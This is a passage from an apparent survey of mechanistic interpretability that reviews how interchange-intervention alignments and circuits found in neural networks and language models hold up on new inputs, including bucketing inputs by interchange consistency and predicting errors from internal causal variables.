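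Both approaches are also in use on larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a "proxy fidelity problem" with systems that researchers study in place of a language model because they are easier to analyze. One such proxy is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activations from features that are easier to interpret. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the proxy, the original model may still have one. The survey suggests treating the proxy as the high-level model in a causal abstraction, so that researchers can intervene on both and compare the results. That would help on the inputs they test, but Friedman's results are a reason to test unfamiliar inputs too.

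In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for each class of image in 48 classifiers and measured whether it stayed the same across visual styles and distinct from the circuits of other classes. The ranking of classifiers by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy on a new style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older measures that compare activations. They also prove that the ranking becomes correct as one samples more styles, but the proof assumes that classifiers with higher accuracy have higher scores. This assumption is the main claim one would want to establish, and its support comes largely from the experiments.

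*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports a related result, that the consistency of a language model's circuit across subtasks predicts several kinds of generalisation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict a large language model's errors from internal causal variables, without needing a population of similar networks. Li's forecasts do need one, because the team could only discover which patterns predict nesting by running many networks on the unfamiliar sequences. Someone with a single language model and no unfamiliar inputs cannot use this method.

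### The missing swaps

Neither bracket study measured IIA. Friedman and co-authors ran the original and simplified networks on the same input and compared their outputs. This is the special case in which base and source are identical, so high agreement doesn't show that the two networks compute their answers in the same way. A drop in agreement alone also doesn't show what would happen to an algorithm's IIA, because the simplified networks had no human-readable variables to swap.

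Li and co-authors intervened by flattening the attention instead of copying in a value from another input. This shows whether a network depends on an attention pattern, but not what the pattern represents. They also had no alignment map, so a hierarchical head is evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, but not that the head holds the result of the nesting test.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) came closer in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They studied two-layer networks on the same language as Friedman, with 20 bracket types and a depth of up to 10, and on four harder languages. In the harder languages, blocking attention from a closing bracket's position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. Probes could decode depth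 and the distance between brackets from the networks' activations, but removing the directions the probes relied on had little effect. Removing the eight dimensions most related to distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 49.

When Sharma and colleagues removed those directions only from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket dropped by 78 to 89 percentage points. The directions therefore seem to help the network find the right bracket, even though removing them elsewhere has little effect on its answers.

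The same study includes something close to an interchange intervention. The team changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, then copied in activations from the unchanged sequence. Copying the vector at the closing position before the second layer's attention had no effect. Copying it afterwards restored the correct answer every time, but Sharma and colleagues note that this was guaranteed. The whole vector came from the unchanged run, and the network uses no information from other positions after that point, so the output had to match that run's, as with the trivial model. The informative result is the lack of effect from the earlier copy, which suggests that the network had not yet retrieved the bracket's type.

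These swaps do not show whether the explanation holds on new structures. The base and source sequences in each pair differed in a single bracket type, so they always had the same structure. The study also includes tests of the probes on longer and deeper sequences than those used to fit them, but the networks had already trained on sequences that long and deep.

A test of IIA would start from an explicit algorithm, such as one that stores the type of the most recent unclosed bracket in a variable T and outputs the matching closing bracket. A researcher could use DAS to find a small subspace for T on seen structures. They could then run the four tests that combine old and new bases and sources, treating seen structures as old and unseen ones as new. None of these three studies ran that experiment, although it would take little compute on small bracket networks.

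## Language models: alignments fitted on one kind of input and tested on another

In pretrained language models, IIA has usually fallen by only a few percentage points when researchers changed the numbers, wording or vocabulary of the prompts. It has fallen much further when longer inputs changed how the model does the task. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of simple tasks, and some of the studies use other scores or never measure IIA on both kinds of input.

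IIA can fall on new inputs for three reasons. The model may get more of them wrong even without a swap. It may still follow the algorithm but store the variable in a different place or form. Or it may use another algorithm, in which case the explanation is wrong for those inputs.

### New numbers and instructions in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to fit and test such alignments in a general-purpose model with billions of parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Models of that size were weak at the time, so the team struggled to find a task with intermediate steps that any of them could do well.

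The prompt gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Amounts went from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The ranges were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on ranges of other widths. It still answered only 85% of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms for the task. They looked for each algorithm's variables at many word positions and layers using boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace. The table shows the best IIA for each algorithm, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

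| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In one example, the base input has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source input has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The right answer to both is no, because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. If the swap gives the base the source's value for "above the lower bound", the base amount counts as within the range and the algorithm says yes. An alignment therefore can't get this swap right by copying the source's answer.

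They then kept the learned alignments fixed and changed the inputs. The first row below uses the algorithm with one bound, which they refitted on a single price range. The other rows use the algorithm with two bounds.

| Test inputs | Accuracy without a swap | IIA on fitting inputs | IIA on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 2.51 to 5.51 instead of 5.49 to 8.49 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| An irrelevant sentence before the instruction | 84% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
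| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | 100% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | 0% | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The test with the new price range is the most informative. The two ranges barely overlap, so a subspace that recorded only whether an amount was above 5.49 would be useless for nearly every amount in the new range. Since IIA did not fall, the subspace probably holds the result of comparing the amount with whatever lower bound the prompt gives.

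Each of these figures is the best score over all positions and layers, so it could hide a change in which position or layer scores best. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the scores across all positions and layers. With irrelevant sentences, these scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. With "True" and "False", the correlation was 0.87, or 0.92 without the top three layers at the last word position. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model combines its comparisons with the answer words there, so a subspace fitted to "yes" and "no" works less well.

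The score of 0.71 on inputs that Alpaca gets wrong should be compared with about 0.5, not 0. The only answers are yes and no, so if the model is wrong and a swap has no effect, its output still matches the algorithm's whenever the swap should have changed the answer. Judging by the random baseline, about half the swaps should change the answer. Wu and colleagues think the model may use the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly miss the right answer.

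When the search was also run on a copy of LLaMA with random weights, IIA reached 69% at some positions, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer, but dropped to 0% on every changed prompt. This makes it unlikely that the search alone produced Alpaca's results. However, the base and source inputs in each test apparently both came from the changed prompts, so the tests don't show whether a value from a "yes" or "no" prompt would work in a "True" or "False" prompt.

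### Rare words and reworded prompts

Few studies in this literature swap activations between different kinds of input, but Makou and colleagues did so in their study of sequence copying. They took the whole activation vector at the last position of a sequence of words from one frequency band and inserted it into the model's run on a sequence from another band. In the four larger of their five models, interchange intervention accuracy was at least 0.94 for all 20 ordered pairs of different bands, and at most 0.004 lower than for swaps within a band.

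The experiment swapped the whole vector, which already contains the answer late in the network, so this result resembles the trivial model. It shows that the answer takes an interchangeable form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way for both. Better evidence for that is that circuits from one band also worked on the others.

Even that transfer was uneven. In the largest model, circuits extracted on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits extracted on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words, so the difference may come from what the search pruned rather than how the model works. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the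 five models.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studies subject-verb agreement, and in some experiments it copies a circuit's activations from one sentence pattern into another. This usually controlled the verb about as well as copying within a pattern, and the circuit also worked for 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. However, the circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Activations from the simplest pattern also failed in the other patterns, although activations from those patterns worked in the simplest one. By the logic of the four kinds of pair, later layers seem able to use the copied number in simple sentences, but the number copied from simple sentences does not seem to be in a form that later layers can use in the other patterns.

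*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) extracted seven circuits from a Qwen model for repeating sequences such as months, weekdays and musical notes. All seven did well enough on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on prompts with different wording. The model's representation of the sequences held up better. It arranges each sequence roughly in a circle, and the planes that the paper had fitted still showed the right order on the new prompts.

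Even if a search finds a different circuit for each wording of a prompt, the model may be using the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues' circuits differed in structure but did the same job. That is a reason for caution about the conclusion of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which found that circuits cluster by prompt template and inferred, roughly, that the model has a different mechanism for each. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded prompts that ask a model to rate sentences. The circuits before and after rewording always shared at least 45% of their combined components, though the connections between components changed. Neither kind of comparison can replace running the old circuit on the new prompts.

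### From one grammatical construction to another

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested a larger change in the inputs. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Questions, relative clauses and several other English constructions contain gaps, and most linguistic theories treat them as closely related.

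The team used DAS to find a single direction in the activations of Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Swapping the value along this direction should make the model expect a gap in a sentence that has none, or the reverse. They fitted directions on some of seven constructions and tested them on others, at each word position and layer. Each evaluation used sentences from one construction at a time, so the base and source probably both came from the new construction. However, a diagram in the paper shows a value from a question being inserted into a different construction.

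Their score is the change in the log-odds of the continuation that fits the source, relative to the one that fits the base. They did not report IIA. A score of 0 means no effect, but a positive score doesn't guarantee that the model's top answer changed. The table gives the average scores implied by their regression for the smallest model, using the best layer at each position. "Animacy" is whether the filler refers to a person or a thing.

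| Test sentences | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in fitting, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction used in fitting, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Testing on a new construction halves the score at the filler but makes little difference at the verb. At both positions, the score drops more when "who" changes to "what" in a familiar construction than when the construction changes and "who" stays. This is surprising because animacy plays no part in the usual grammatical account of gaps. However, the change to "what" also brings in other verbs and replaces "him" with "it", so part of the effect may come from the different words.

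As controls, Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions on choosing between "is" and "are" and on predicting whether an object follows verbs such as "ran" and "liked". The directions had significantly less effect on these tasks, so they do more than make the model more likely to predict a full stop.

Transfer was better between constructions with similar grammar. At every position, it helped if both constructions appeared in the same grammatical setting, such as inside a verb phrase. Frequency also seemed to matter. Directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, perhaps because models reuse mechanisms from constructions they encounter often. In a collection of 16,622 sentences, the researchers found 308 embedded questions, such as "I know who the man liked", but only six pseudoclefts, such as "Who the man liked was…". Relative clauses were the most common, with 504 examples,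 yet their directions transferred poorly. The researchers attribute this to the unusual grammar of relative clauses, but such explanations are hard to test with so few constructions.

Directions fitted on one-clause sentences transferred less well to longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", lost most of their effect at "said", and gradually recovered by "liked". The model processes text from left to right, and nothing before "said" indicates a second clause. Averaging over the whole sentence would have hidden where the effect dropped.

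### Longer lists

Suppose a prompt lists what several people love and then asks about one of them. Earlier researchers had found evidence that language models answer by finding that person's position in the list, such as second, and then retrieving the item at that position. Most of the strong evidence came from lists of two or three, where nearly every entry is either first or last.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on lists of up to 20 entries, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied the whole activation vector at the last word, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, without learning an alignment map. The base and source lists were the same length, with the entries in a different order, as in this short example.

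| Position | Base list | Source list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |

The base question is about Tim and the source question is about Ann. What the model answers after the swap depends on what the copied vector contains:

- **Position:** the source question is about entry 2, so the answer is jam.
- **Name:** the source question is about Ann, so the answer is ale.
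- **A pointer to the source's answer:** the answer is pie.
- **Nothing relevant:** the answer remains tea.

With 20 entries, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, which is the IIA of the algorithm that retrieves by position. In the two models tested at every list length from 3 to 20, position remained reliable at the edges but became steadily less reliable in the middle as the list grew.

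Longer lists also make prompts longer, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all prompts were the same length. The results hardly changed, so the number of entries matters more than the number of words. Choosing at random among 12 phrasings for each entry made no difference either.

They then built an algorithm that combines position, name and pointer, and fitted its weights to one model's answers on lists of 20. The table shows how closely this algorithm and simpler versions predicted the model's probabilities for the 20 possible answers after a swap, averaged over three types of question. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

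| What the algorithm uses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Exact position | 0.44 |
| Nothing (all 20 answers equally likely) | 0.50 |
| Name and pointer | 0.67 |
| Approximate position | 0.76 |
| Exact position, name and pointer | 0.85 |
| Approximate position, name and pointer | 0.95 |

Using the name and the pointer as well as exact position raises the score from 0.44 to 0.85, and letting the position be approximate raises it to 0.95. In many of the wrong predictions in the middle of the list, the model chose an entry close to the one that the position indicated. The original account therefore fails partly because the model's representation of position becomes imprecise, and partly because the model also uses names and pointers.

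The score of 0.95 was measured on new combinations of positions in lists of the same length, so it doesn't show that the weights would work elsewhere. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, the pattern was stable at first, even with ten times as many words. With more filler, names lost influence. At 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), information about position had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first entry.

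The failure of retrieval by position shows up only on pairs for which the rival algorithms predict different answers. When position indicated the same entry as the name or the pointer, the model consistently gave that entry as its answer. A researcher who tested only such pairs would have found a high IIA for retrieval by position, even in the middle of a long list.

### Telling the three causes apart

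The table shows what one would expect from each cause in its pure form. In practice, several can occur together.

| Cause of the lower IIA | Answers without a swap | New alignment fitted on the new inputs | Pairs on which rival algorithms disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the task wrong | often wrong | IIA stays low, except on inputs that the model gets right | when the model is right, answers fit the original algorithm |
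| The variable has moved | mostly right | IIA recovers | answers fit the original algorithm once the swap uses the new place |
| The model uses another algorithm | may be right | IIA stays low | answers fit a rival |

**Task errors** are easy to measure and can be large. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in numerals and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. A model with these accuracies would get both members of a randomly chosen pair right about 76% of the time with numerals, 13% in English, 3% in Spanish and 0.5% in Italian. IIA would probably be very low in Italian under any alignment.

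One obvious remedy is to test only inputs that the model gets right. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did something similar when fitting alignments, dropping training sentences that the model handled incorrectly. But this can make an abstraction look more general than it is. For each model, de Varda and colleagues identified the 1% of units that mattered most for sums in numerals. The model almost always got a sum in words wrong when these units had little influence on it, and was right more often when they had more. Keeping only correct answers would therefore favour the inputs on which the model works as it does with numerals. It is better to report IIA both with and without the filter, along with the share of inputs that pass it.

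Their results also show that task errors and a change of mechanism can occur together. The most important units for numerals and for English words had an overlap of 0.145 (the number of shared units divided by the number in either or both sets). The overlap between numerals and Italian words was 0.069, and two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. The models seem to use partly different units for sums written in words than for sums written in numerals, but de Varda and colleagues note that they did not establish which algorithm any of these units carry out.

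If a variable has moved, a new alignment fitted on the new inputs should find it, with the algorithm unchanged. If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) recovers on held-out pairs, the explanation still works but needs a new alignment map. The same fit should fail on an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds, the map itself may be producing the high IIA. Pairs that combine an old input with a new one can then show whether the later layers can use the variable in its old form as well as its new one.

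It is tempting to look for such moves without running any swaps. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study the directions in which a layer's activations are largest. For an activation vector h, they compute M, the average of h hᵀ over the inputs, and take its r leading directions. They prove that

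distance between old and new directions ≤ (2/γ) × ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ measures how clearly the leading directions stand out on the old inputs. They use this to repair sparse autoencoders by turning their features towards the new directions.

However, a change in these directions doesn't prove that a variable has moved. Suppose the old inputs of the three-number network have y = 0, the new inputs have x = 0, and the other digits vary. The two leading directions are the first and third units on the old inputs, but the second and third on the new ones. Each unit still holds the same number as before, so an alignment that was correct for all digits is still correct.

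**A change of algorithm** is the hardest cause to establish, because a failed fit can have other explanations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. In two versions of a model, IIA was only 3.1% and 9.4% on the pairs used to choose among fits, and 1.6% and 12.5% on held-out problems. The low held-out scores don't show a failure to generalise, because the alignments had never worked well.

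Such a result leaves open whether the model lacks the variable, stores it in a form that DAS can't isolate, or stores it somewhere the researchers didn't look. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could conclude more because they had specified the alternatives in advance. Many of the swaps that failed to produce the answer predicted from position produced the one predicted from the name or the pointer, which is positive evidence for another mechanism.

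## Sorting inputs by whether the abstraction holds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured IIA separately for each position and found that retrieval by position fails in the middle of long lists. To do that, they had to suspect that position mattered. Researchers can also start without a suspicion by running swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, grouping the inputs by which swaps succeed, and then looking at what the inputs in each group have in common.

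### Groups of interchangeable inputs

Two inputs are interchange-consistent if the network and the algorithm agree after a swap in each direction, with each input serving once as base and once as source. One can draw this as a graph with a point for each input and a line between each interchange-consistent pair. If a line joins every pair of inputs in a set, the abstraction holds exactly for swaps within that set.

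In the three-number network, the hypothesis that the first unit holds x + y succeeds exactly when the base and source inputs have the same y. If all inputs are digits, the 1,000 inputs form ten groups of 100, one for each value of y. Someone who lists each group's members will see that y never varies within a group, and may suspect that the unit does not depend on y.

The density of a graph is the share of pairs that a line connects. It is usually lower than IIA, since a line requires success in both directions. If the density is D, IIA over pairs of different inputs lies between D and (1 + D)/2, because an unconnected pair can still succeed in one direction. For example, if the density is 24%, IIA can be anywhere from 24% to 62%.

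*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied this idea to BERT. BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The proposed algorithm stores which of the two words is more general, and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". At the most promising of 36 places in the network, the researchers ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples. A simple search found four separate sets with perfect agreement, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

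Together these sets cover only 9% of the examples, although the search could have missed larger sets. The largest set looked coherent because its examples used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words.

The 2020 paper also explains why a perfect set can be worthless. If the variable has the same value on every input in the set, no swap within the set should change the output, so even a part of the network with no influence on the output would pass. The researchers therefore accepted only sets that contained both relations between words. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues similarly required each set to include at least one swap that should change the answer. They used a harder task and 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly. They found sizeable sets for BERT and much smaller ones for an older type of network, and wrote that their explanation was valid only on those sets.

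### The bucketing method

Requiring perfect agreement is very strict, because one failed swap is enough to keep two inputs apart. Li and colleagues, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relax the requirement and add a way to place new inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for a variable, using DAS or any other method.
3. Run swaps between all pairs in a sample and look for a large group with a density of at least 0.98. Remove that group and repeat if necessary. The inputs left over form a final group.
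4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, either from a description of the input or from the network's activations.

Finding the largest such group is too slow for big graphs, so step 3 uses an approximate search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the density highest, until any addition would push the density below 0.98. The last inputs added can be poor fits. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and 2% of them is 99, so one input's swaps could fail with all 99 others.

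### Recovering an algorithm for a logic task

In the first of three experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six symbols and report whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C each depend on whether two of the symbols match. The model answered 99.7% of test prompts correctly. They deliberately began with a hypothesis that has only one variable, the final answer. DAS located this variable almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and also found an alignment at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

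Sorting the inputs by their swaps at this earlier position gave two groups. In one, "A and B" was false, so the answer was simply C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the answer was true regardless of C. This is roughly what one would expect if the position holds only C:

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap, if the position holds C |
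|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's C | source's C |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | source's C |
| true | false | source's C | true |

The outputs in the last two rows differ whenever the source's C is false. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in 3 of 16 swaps, so IIA would be 81%, close to the observed figure.

Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at one position and less well at an earlier one, in layer 5. They sorted the inputs again, this time using swaps at the earlier position, and found a group in which A was always false. This suggested splitting "A and B" into its two parts. After two rounds they had the full algorithm, in which the model first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" would have given the same answers.

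Agreement within some of these groups is weak evidence. Where "A and B" is true, the answer never varies, so a position with no influence would also pass. The second round has the same problem, because "A and B" is false whenever A is false. Separate DAS searches for C and A provide better evidence, since they located these variables at the two positions that the sorting had singled out. The researchers had also written the task themselves, so they could easily recognise "A and B" as the missing variable. On an unfamiliar task, somebody would have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

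### Lists and languages

The second experiment also tested retrieval from lists. Gemma-2-2B read ten entries such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was again that the model looks up an entry by its position. Each swap replaced the whole activation vector at the last word in layer 15. Among 512 correctly answered prompts, only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent.

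The main group consisted mostly of questions about entries 1, 2, 3 and 10, while questions about entries 4 to 9 made up most of the remainder. The method had thus recovered the known pattern without anyone plotting the results by position. Li and colleagues then tested two classifiers on new prompts of the same kind:

| How the classifier chooses prompts for the main group | IIA | Density |
|---|---|---|
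| The question is about entry 1, 2, 3 or 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Features of the model's activations, from a sparse autoencoder | 98% | 97% |

If all ten positions are equally common, the position rule accepts 40% of prompts, and 16% of all pairs lie within the group. The density is 81% within the group and 24% overall, so it is only about 13% among all other pairs, and the rule separates the pairs well. High agreement in this group is also meaningful, because about three quarters of its swaps should change which position the model looks up.

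The second classifier's better score suggests that the model's activations contain information, beyond the position in the question, about which prompts will work. But a classifier can raise IIA by accepting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison also needs the share of prompts that each classifier accepts.

In the third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences stating facts about cities, such as the language people speak in Paris. The team trained a version of DAS to find a subspace that controls the language without affecting the city's country, continent, time zone or coordinates. The subspace had an IIA of just 14.3% on held-out data, and only about 10% of pairs were interchange-consistent. Sorting the inputs produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a mixed third group with a very low IIA. A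 classifier that used the model's activations reproduced these groups with 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves some structure within each language but fails between languages. The first half of this conclusion seems too generous. If both cities are English-speaking, swapping the language should leave the answer as "English", and an alignment that changed nothing would always get this right. It would also sort the cities perfectly by language. Training may have encouraged this, because half of the objective rewards leaving the other facts about a city unchanged, which is easiest if the swap does very little. The 98% scores are therefore no evidence that the subspace represents language, and the failures between languages are the informative result.

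The 2020 and 2021 studies would have rejected a group containing only one language, since none of its swaps should change the answer. The bucketing method has no rule against such groups. A simple remedy would be to report each group's IIA on only the swaps that should change the output.

### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues use a similar graph to assign different inputs to different algorithms, rather than to find where one algorithm works. They treat the whole as a single high-level model, which they call a combined causal model. To add three numbers x, y and z, one such model could add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified when x is larger.

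That last part is the trivial model, which has perfect IIA but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both accuracy, which is the IIA within the parts, and coverage, which they call strength and which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. One can usually raise either by lowering the other. In the three-number network with y = 0 in 95% of inputs, the hypothesis that the first unit holds x + y has an IIA of 100% on 95% of inputs, or 90% on all of them.

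To build a combined model, the researchers first choose a minimum IIA. For each candidate algorithm, they add inputs to a set in order of how many successful swaps each input has, as long as the IIA within the set stays above the minimum. They keep the algorithm with the largest set, remove its inputs, and repeat the search on the rest.

The experiments used GPT-2 small on two tasks. The first was adding three numbers from 1 to 10. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher. The second was evaluating logical expressions with two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, single algorithms had perfect agreement on at most about half of these inputs. A combination of two reached 75%, and another reached 88%. When the minimum was only 80%, every algorithm covered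 all the inputs on its own, so combining them gained nothing.

These percentages look less impressive when compared with those of an alignment that does nothing. If the variable is X, one of the two truth values, no swap of X should change the answer on the 32 inputs where X is true, so an alignment that does nothing has perfect agreement on half of the inputs. A second one, for X after any negation, can have perfect agreement on half of the remaining 32. Together they cover 75% of inputs, the same as one of the reported combinations. The fitted alignments did contain some information, since they reached an IIA of 80% over all inputs, against about 75% for an alignment that does nothing. The combination with 88% coverage also beats the two that do nothing. For adding numbers, an alignment for x that does nothing would cover only 10% of inputs at perfect agreement, so arithmetic is the better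 test.

Pîslar and colleagues also did not test their method on new inputs. They ran swaps between all possible inputs and used the results to assign an algorithm to each input. This produces a list rather than a rule, so a user could not work out from it which algorithm applies to a sum with a number above 10. They also measured accuracy only within each part, so the results don't show what happens when base and source belong to different parts.

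### The effect of choosing groups by their scores

Because the groups were chosen for high agreement, their size is better evidence of a real boundary than the agreement itself. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were connected at random, the largest group with perfect agreement would have only about seven or eight members. A group that includes most questions about four of the ten positions is much too large to have arisen by chance. The classifier's results on new prompts are further evidence that the boundary is real.

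But the useless alignments show that randomness is not the only alternative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should run their whole analysis on systems known to lack the mechanism in question. For bucketing, this could mean sorting the same inputs with an alignment that does nothing and with one fitted to an untrained copy of the network, then checking whether the real alignment produces larger or more accurate groups.

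Another safeguard is to form the groups without looking at the scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) groups inputs by which connections in the network matter most for each one, then finds a separate circuit for each group and tests it on the others. Its results show why one good overall score isn't enough. A score of 1 means matching the full model, and 0 means doing no better than with the circuit removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on retrieval from lists, while a circuit for retrieval scored 0.60 on retrieval and 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on retrieval.

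They also compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth entry in a list. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, an approach that seems right for bucketing too. When swaps between two groups fail, the network may be using two algorithms, or it may store the same variable in two forms.

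### Using the groups on new inputs

A stated domain is more useful than an average to someone who wants to rely on the abstraction. To predict the effect of a swap, a user can apply the position rule by checking whether both questions are about entries 1, 2, 3 or 10. If they are, the algorithm should be right about 90% of the time; otherwise, the user knows not to rely on it. The rule needs only the text of the prompt, while the more accurate classifier also needs access to the model's activations.

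Starting by removing the prompts that the model answers wrongly makes such a domain harder to use. This hardly mattered in the logic and list experiments, because the model answered at least 98% of prompts correctly. But it may be wrong far more often on shifted inputs, and a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell whether a prompt belongs to the domain.

The classifiers have been tested only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. In the list experiment, the new prompts had ten entries and used the same sentence pattern and small set of names and objects. A classifier trained this way must assign every prompt to one of the groups it was trained on, even if the prompt is in another language or the list is much longer. A separate check could flag unfamiliar prompts, but the abstraction may still hold on them, as the alignment in the trained Pythia model held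 for new names.

Even a simple rule can be ambiguous on shifted inputs. In a list of ten, the tenth entry is also the last, so experiments on such lists can't show whether the domain should include "the tenth entry" or "the last entry". In a list of 20 these are different entries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval by position would work for the last but often fail for the tenth, so a rule written for "the tenth entry" would wrongly include many cases.

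## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs from internal causal variables

Huang and colleagues predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt is right. They run swaps on the prompt to check whether the model computes the algorithm's variable in the usual way. A classifier that sorts inputs into known groups is of little use when a prompt is unlike any in its training data. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that an abstraction fitted on familiar inputs can be useful on unfamiliar ones.

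Huang and colleagues first take an algorithm that earlier researchers proposed for a task and use DAS to locate its variables in the model, training only on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. They then keep the alignment fixed and swap the variables' values from new inputs into runs on these familiar inputs. They explain on a conference poster that a model that solves a task probably has a systematic way of doing so, and that if it uses the same mechanism on a new input, its answer there is probably right too.

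### Counterfactual simulation

The main method is counterfactual simulation. One task is a version of indirect object identification, which the Pythia experiments also used. The algorithm's variable records whether the right answer, the name that occurs only once, is the first or second name introduced. Suppose DAS located this variable on prompts with common American names, and a new prompt has names in Chinese characters: "Ouyang Xiu and Li Qingzhao were working at the school. Ouyang Xiu decided to give a book to". The model answers "Li Qingzhao".

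1. Infer the variable's value from the model's answer. Li Qingzhao is the second person, so the value should be "second".
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations in the variable's subspace.
3. Copy them into the run on a verified prompt, such as "Mary and Tom were working at the bank. Tom decided to give a pen to". The model's normal answer is "Mary", but with the value "second" the algorithm outputs "Tom".
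4. Check whether the model now answers "Tom".
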